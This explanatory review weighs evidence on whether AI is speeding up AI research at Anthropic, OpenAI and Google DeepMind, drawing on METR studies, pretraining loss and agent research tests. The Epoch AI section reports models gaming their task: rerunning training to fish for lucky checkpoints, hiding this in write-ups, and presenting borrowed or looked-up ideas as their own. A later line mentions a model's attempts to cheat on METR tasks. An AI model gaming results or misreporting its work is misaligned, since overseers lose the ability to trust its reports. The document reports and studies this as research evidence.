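METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to distinguish the value of AI-assisted work from its speed. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but gain very little if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

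The median respondent said that AI made their work 3 times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. Both questions are close to the definition of labour uplift. A company could therefore get an answer twice as high if it asks its staff only about speed instead of value.

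METR had reasons to think even the lower numbers were too high. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed, on two or more of the questions, that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about its earlier research on how badly people judge such gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also include too many enthusiasts.

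The earlier research was a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown found in this trial is out of date and isn't evidence that AI slows programmers down in late 2026. The METR study that put uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, was the follow-up to this trial and used the tools of late 2025. The first trial is still relevant because competent programmers, asked about work they had just finished, were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

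The 2026 survey provides some weak evidence that people still overestimate how much AI helps them. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown. The comparison is loose because the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work. The error is also hard to correct for, since nobody knows whether people overestimate today's much better tools by the same amount.

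OpenAI's question about headcount avoids part of the problem because respondents say what they would give up instead of estimating a speedup. METR asked a similar question and found that the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI tools for that month. METR considered this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied so widely, and suggested that a better study would take the tools away from some people for a month. An AI company could run such a trial on its own research teams, but the more useful the agents become, the more research it would lose.

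### Google DeepMind and AlphaEvolve

OpenAI has measured how its staff use agents, while Google DeepMind's best-known evidence is its account of particular improvements that an AI system found. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced this system, AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to improve computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts to change and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini proposes changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

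Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made code for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training a model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The company said that this kind of optimisation used to take experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments.

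A Gemini model had therefore helped make training Gemini models cheaper, which is recursive self-improvement in a literal sense. But the gain was small compared with ordinary progress. If better algorithms make training about 3.2 times as efficient each year, as in Aschenbrenner's trend, a 1% saving is worth about three days of progress. It would still be worth a lot of money to Google, which spends heavily on computing.

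AlphaEvolve automates much of the building and testing in research. It writes new code and doesn't just adjust settings, so calling it another "glorified hyperparameter search", as Narayanan might, undersells it somewhat. But it only works on problems where a program can score the answer, and people choose the problem and decide how to score it.

It is also hard to generalise from a few impressive results. METR (2026) points out that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are skewed towards successes, and that the size of those contributions is difficult to compare with what people did. The AlphaEvolve results don't show how many attempts failed, or how much Google's engineers achieved by other means over the same period. They also date from before most of OpenAI's staff switched to agents, so they are a poor guide to how much work Google DeepMind's researchers delegate now.

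## Whether AI has sped up progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

Agent hours and finished tasks can rise a lot while a company's models improve no faster than before. The best evidence on how fast models are improving comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal records in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was probably the main reason. OpenAI has since published its own record, which shows a much sharper change but is harder to attribute to AI.

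### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time staff. The researchers held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also showed them measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

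Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic showed METR more than METR had expected to see, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and what the staff told it.

Sceptics have objected that Anthropic arranged the assessment shortly before a planned stock market listing. Anthropic did invite METR, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies beyond access to their models and free use of them. It also isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. Faster research might please investors, but the same finding brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial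 acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))),

where *k* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index uses whichever values best fit all the known scores.

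METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the past year's gains would have taken about two years.

Including unreleased models changes this result. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and no lasting change of pace. METR could add the unreleased models to the timeline by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to each one. Including the newest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 in an Anthropic system card, the document the company publishes with a new model.

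METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as before, though some members disagreed. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate doesn't cover work that is hard to specify, which is the work the sceptics expect people to keep.

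### How firm the figure is

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Under the formula, a model that goes from 90% to 96% on a benchmark has gained about as much capability as one that goes from 50% to 73%. That is reasonable if the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, but if they are only slightly harder, the formula overstates the gain. Recent models score near the top of many benchmarks, so this error would mostly affect the period when Anthropic seems to have sped up.

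The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Adding them changes the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which in turn can change the scores of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap:

- Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. The true speed-up would then be closer to 1.4.
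- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Comparing them with more heavily tuned models would then presumably understate Anthropic's progress, and 1.9 would be the better figure.

METR's other results don't settle which explanation is right. But even a speed-up of 1.4 is large compared with what forecasters expected at the start of the year.

A slow baseline could also exaggerate the change, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic had gone through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist builds on this to offer an alternative explanation. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change then,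 but it rose by about the same factor in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have made the same improvement in training a year later. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up.

The earlier acceleration is well documented. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its index rose about 90% faster than before. Its later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. The report found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so if nostalgebraist is right, METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its pace before Anthropic had caught up.

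METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It mainly uses AI to explain why progress was still fast a year later. A better way of training would make the trend line steeper once, while growing help from AI should make it steeper with each generation of models. So far nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the change, but a year of sparse and noisy scores is too little to rule out a gentle curve.

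Mythos may also have been a one-time jump. Todd considered this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Mythos was new, and thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's unreleased models now make a jump alone less plausible. But in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous dprkay redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. A jump would therefore make the estimated acceleration at Anthropic smaller, but would not eliminate it.

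### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. In Aschenbrenner's trend lines, compute and algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude of progress a year. By a rough calculation from those figures, compute would have to grow about 25-fold a year (1.4 orders of magnitude) instead of about threefold to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast on its own. METR had Anthropic's compute figures for each stage of training, and a change of that size would be hard to miss.

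Extra compute for experiments could still be part of the cause, as Tadepalli suspected, because a company can give its researchers more chips without using more in its final training runs. Hiring could also have contributed, and one Anthropic employee told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another pointed to AI, explaining that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas.

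METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which gives a progress multiplier of about 1.7. The *AI 2027* forecasters used this multiplier in November, when they moved their dates earlier.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 estimate. METR called it subjective, Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI was the main cause. The only remaining public evidence is the evidence against training compute as the explanation and some remarks from interviews. This evidence makes AI a plausible main cause, but it gives someone who starts out thinking that AI deserves 40% of the credit little reason to change their mind.

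Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it and, in a passage quoted by Brinsa, wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

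Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts with the same access might have reached a different figure. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that competitors could learn from its research methods, is only weak evidence that something has changed, since any AI company could say the same in an ordinary year.

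### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates of their own speedup. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Nobody chose a representative sample, colleagues could presumably see one another's votes, and METR's studies of programmers had already shown that people judge such gains badly. In METR's (2026) survey last spring, technical workers expected AI to make their work only 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

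In an earlier and more careful survey in March, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a true fourfold labour uplift, which would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding, as very unlikely.

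Counting code is less subjective but has its own problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figure implies for research as a whole. If a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every standard economic model Kwa tried gives a labour uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption is also questionable, because AI tends to make code longer and people ask for more of it when it takes them no effort.

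These figures make it plausible that Anthropic's researchers work at least twice as fast as they would without AI, but they can't show whether the uplift is closer to 2 or 12. Cotra infers an uplift of about 10 from the speed of Anthropic's progress. That inference assumes METR's figures are right, so it can't support them.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic has discussed the automation of its research in several risk reports. In the first that METR reviewed, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

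In August, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products. It said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident about this, because scores on its most concrete tests were near the maximum and no longer reflected improvements.

METR also read the private version of the report, which Brinsa quotes. In it, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because Anthropic's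 public wording was accurate but could equally have described a speed-up of 1.3.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for managing severe risks, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026. A model meets the threshold under two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
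- It is plausible that AI's automation of the research is responsible, and not growth in compute or other inputs.

In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

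On the published numbers, whether Anthropic has met the threshold is a close call. METR's figure of 1.9 is slightly under 2, and the policy's baseline is stricter than METR's because it uses the fastest sustained rate rather than the average over a period that included a slow stretch. Two details favour Cotra's view. The first condition requires Anthropic only to expect a doubled pace, so Anthropic has arguably met it if it thinks it will reach that pace soon. The second requires only that AI's responsibility be plausible, and METR's guess of 80% goes well beyond that. It is therefore hard to see how Anthropic could expect to meet the threshold "imminently" without having met it already, unless it reads "expect" more narrowly than Cotra does.

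### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has not let outsiders examine its research as METR did at Anthropic, but in November it published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which traces the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Then

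loss = average of −log(*p*), and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Lower is better.

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

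Researchers would normally expect a company that increases its compute at a steady rate to see its models' loss fall more and more slowly. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the previous one did.

But this doesn't mean that OpenAI is making progress seven times as fast. Each order of magnitude of effective compute reduces loss by less than the last, so for loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must grow by at least seven times as many orders of magnitude a year. If OpenAI's pretraining had been on a normal trend of about one order of magnitude a year, it would now have to be gaining seven or more. More likely, its pretraining had been improving unusually slowly.

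Gw (2026) makes essentially this argument in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the ideas developed in the meantime, and then trained on the larger supply of chips it had built up. AI needn't have contributed much. Gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

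Suppose that pretraining stalled in early 2024 and that the steeper fitted line continued until November 2026. Loss would then have fallen by about 0.16 in two and three quarter years, or 0.06 a year, which is 2.7 times the old rate. A long delay followed by a burst can therefore make a moderate acceleration look enormous. The growth in OpenAI's compute could account for a good part of the remaining acceleration. AI may also have contributed to the later models, since OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with helping to produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

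The sample could also exaggerate the change, because code from OpenAI's own software is a narrow kind of text and newer models may have trained on more code like it. They would then predict the sample better without having improved as much at anything else.

Benchmarks do not show the same break for OpenAI. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 147.1 with o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, about 13 points a year. That data ends just after the loss began to fall faster. But on 5 December METR was still trying to explain why OpenAI's loss had departed from its trend although the index and a similar measure, MCI, had not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's research note.

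METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer a hard question, so their benchmark scores depend on both how well they predict text and how much they gain from this reasoning. A model could be much better at prediction and still score only slightly higher if it gained less from its long reasoning. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

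Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record is good evidence that its pretraining improved very quickly in 2026. It is much weaker evidence that its models improved that quickly overall, and weaker still that AI caused the improvement.

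### Measured against the forecasts

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both forecast how much AI would have sped up progress by about now. Their numbers measure different quantities, so comparing them directly is misleading.

| Source | Period | Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, slower path | 2026/27 | 1.5 to 2 | How fast people get research work done |
| *AI 2027* | Early 2026 | 1.5 | Algorithmic progress, compared with no help from AI |
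| *AI 2027* | January 2027 | 3 | Algorithmic progress, compared with no help from AI |
| METR, from AECI | Since October 2025 | 1.9 | All of Anthropic's progress on benchmarks, whatever the cause |
| METR, counting only AI's share | October 2026 | About 1.7 | The part of that progress due to AI |
| Anthropic's staff polls | October 2026 | About 12 | How much faster staff think they work |
| Cotra, Denain and Cunningham | Since February 2026 | 7.1 | The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, whatever the cause |

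Comparing Anthropic with *AI 2027* requires converting the 1.7 into a figure for algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally contribute half of all progress and AI speeds up only that half, algorithms must be improving 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI. That is between the scenario's figures for early 2026 (1.5) and January 2027. Anthropic is about two months ahead of the scenario if the fictional company stays at 1.5 until its next model arrives in January, and roughly on schedule if the company speeds up steadily until then.

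The *AI 2027* team estimated a lead of five months. The same measurement would imply a lead that long if algorithms normally contribute much less than half of progress, because algorithmic progress would then have to speed up more to produce the same overall result. The evidence is stronger for the claim that Anthropic was keeping up with *AI 2027* in late 2026 than for any particular number of months.

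Even that claim depends on METR's central estimate. METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9. The same conversion turns 1.1 into an algorithmic speed-up of only about 1.2, which is less than the scenario had in early 2026, and 2.9 into about 4, which the scenario reaches in March 2027 with a superhuman coder. All these figures assume that AI's share is 80%.

The measurement and the scenario also have different baselines. *AI 2027* compares progress with a world in which AI gives no help, while METR compares it with 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI. That makes the measured multiplier slightly too low for the comparison. A bigger problem is that METR counts points on an index, while both forecasts use effective compute. Twice as many points a year means twice as many orders of magnitude of effective compute only if each order of magnitude always adds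 the same number of points. Reasoning models changed the pace of the index in 2024, so that assumption is at best approximately true.

Aschenbrenner's slower path is easier to compare because its figure for 2026/27 is lower and describes only how fast people work. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has already sped up progress there by 1.7 times, and its researchers' work must have sped up by more than that, because progress also depends on compute. That would put the company ahead of the path's first stage more than a year before the period ends, but still well short of the threefold speed-up he expected in 2027/28.

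## Whether AI can carry a research project without people

AI can greatly speed up a company's research while people still choose the questions and judge the results. But OpenAI's goal for March 2028, as Pachocki first described it, requires a system that can carry out a larger project from start to finish. In 2026, two groups tested this ability directly by giving agents a problem that human researchers had already worked on in a paper the models had not seen. In both tests, the agents did far worse than the human researchers.

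### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test, which covers the whole process from having an idea to making it work. Its yardstick is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Developers use SDPO in post-training, the work they do on a model after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. They had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, enough to run eight GPUs for just over two weeks, and no internet access.

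Sol's method improved the scores, apparently because it copied earlier methods that Sol had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training times and excluded gains made in ways that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method didn't improve the scores.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both presented borrowed ideas as new.

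Inflated results would be a serious problem for automated research even if the methods had been better. A company saves much less time if people have to check every result, and thousands of agents building on each other's inflated results could waste a lot of compute before anyone noticed.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. Their scores are hard to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra, which got the highest score of all, searched the code it was given for "SDPO" and based its method on a partial version of it, without mentioning this. It therefore probably relied more on memory than on invention, and nobody can tell how well it would have done if it hadn't seen the paper.

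Even so, no model matched the original paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up, although the method works. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models struggled to make a known good idea work, so a lack of good ideas can't be the whole explanation.

A human team with the same compute might not have matched SDPO either, since most research ideas fail and Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded. One paper is also a very small sample. The result is good evidence that the leading models of mid-2026 couldn't reliably invent a competitive training method on demand, but it doesn't show how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

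### Two papers that the experts rejected

The other test is the basis for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that agents can't yet do open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is working on data unlike the data it was built for.

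An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of API credit, rented GPUs and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing. The only obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

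The agents failed at judging which hypotheses to keep and how much evidence was enough. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped the ideas when the tests failed. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents weren't short of money, because both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

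The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, even though they needed to rethink the experiments.

This might mean that models are better at recognising bad research than at avoiding it. If so, developers could use an AI reviewer to train them to do better research, and progress could be quick. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

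Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not hide or misrepresent experiments. They started with more appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The task may explain the difference, since Epoch AI gave its models a score to beat and a paper has no single score.

Two questions are too few to generalise from. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex produced nearly all the same failures, so the cause wasn't just one model or one set of tools. But none of these runs used GPT-6 Astra or anything newer.

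Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended in this way. Much of that work may be steady improvement on a well-defined measure. If most algorithmic progress comes from that kind of work, agents could automate a large part of it even if NeurIPS would reject the papers they write.

### Projects that agents have completed

Agents have already beaten people at AI research tasks that have a well-defined measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, including a 2026 project in automated alignment research by Wen and colleagues. In that project, agents working in parallel found better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. Wen and colleagues reported an improvement over human researchers in a limited comparison. In another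 project, by the company Prime Intellect, agents looked for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline.

The agents in these projects proposed ideas, tested them and used the results to choose what to try next, which is most of a research cycle. But people had already picked the problem and written a program to score every attempt. In the other experiments, the agents went wrong when deciding what would count as success.

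OpenAI's best example is closer to everyday work at an AI company. In July, the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder. Kirgis and colleagues write that OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Luna is a paid product, so the result had to be good enough to release. Still, Sol could probably rely on methods that OpenAI's researchers had already developed for larger models. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), also from July, OpenAI judged that no GPT-5.6 model had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

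In June, Anthropic made the broader claim that Claude could handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. How much that figure matters depends on which decisions people kept, because someone who makes one decision in twenty can still be in charge if that decision is which project to fund.

A few AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had got into the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer its reviewers. Peer review is an unreliable test. The NeurIPS conference has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results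 suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in.

### Why a proof is easier to search for than a research direction

AI's most impressive results in 2026 were in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Solving such a problem can require a long chain of steps in which any error ruins the rest, so these results are strong evidence that AI can sustain difficult work. But an open problem in mathematics comes with a precise question that people already agree is worth answering, and someone can check a proposed proof without knowing how many earlier attempts failed. An agent can therefore try thousands of approaches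 and keep the one that works. Judging a research direction, by contrast, may take months of experiments, and their results can be misleading.

A little arithmetic shows how much the checking matters. Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's ideas are good, and that a judge approves all the good ones but also a share *f* of the bad ones. Then

share of approved ideas that are good = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

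For computer-checked proofs, *f*, the share of bad results that are wrongly approved, is practically zero, so every approved proof is right even if good ones are rare. If one research idea in a thousand is good and the judge wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones, only about 2% of the approved ideas are good. A company would have to test about fifty approved ideas to find one that works, and each test uses compute. Better judgement would raise the share of approved ideas that are good, but generating more ideas wouldn't.

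Checkable work is also easier to train for, as the sceptics argue, but ability in one checkable field doesn't fully carry over even to another checkable field. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

METR has begun to test judgement directly. In November it reported on a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the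 bar".

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried to automate its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models in October scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two newest models didn't meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. These results cover many kinds of office work, so they are less direct evidence about AI research than the two tests of whole projects. But they include the newest models, and they make it less likely that the next release fixed the failures seen in the summer.

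### Tasks of a month by March 2028

Time horizons are the usual basis for predicting when agents will manage longer projects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates them, by fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success on each task to the time a skilled person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works.

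This number grew faster than expected in 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecast already looked much too conservative.

METR then ran short of difficult tasks, and in May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes tasks that would take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles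 roughly every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours and a working month is 160, the horizon has to double twice to reach a month. After *m* months, with a doubling time of *d* months, it will be

horizon = 40 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours.

March 2028 is 16 months after the update. The table also shows the result for two slower rates, which METR (2026) calculated in January.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon reaches a month | Horizon in March 2028 |
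|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | June 2027 | About 870 hours, over five months of work |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023 | August 2027 | About 530 hours, over three months |
| 6.5 months | All models since 2019 | December 2027 | About 220 hours, under six weeks |

At all three rates, the horizon would be longer than a month by OpenAI's deadline, and at the two faster rates it would also exceed the roughly 300 hours implied by Pachocki's October 2025 remarks. The conclusion holds even if the starting point is far too high. If the true horizon in November was only ten hours, it would still reach a month in early 2028 at the current rate.

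Such an error is possible because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. METR (2026) found in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. The calculation also assumes that the doubling continues for another 16 months, which requires enough compute and no slowdown by companies or governments.

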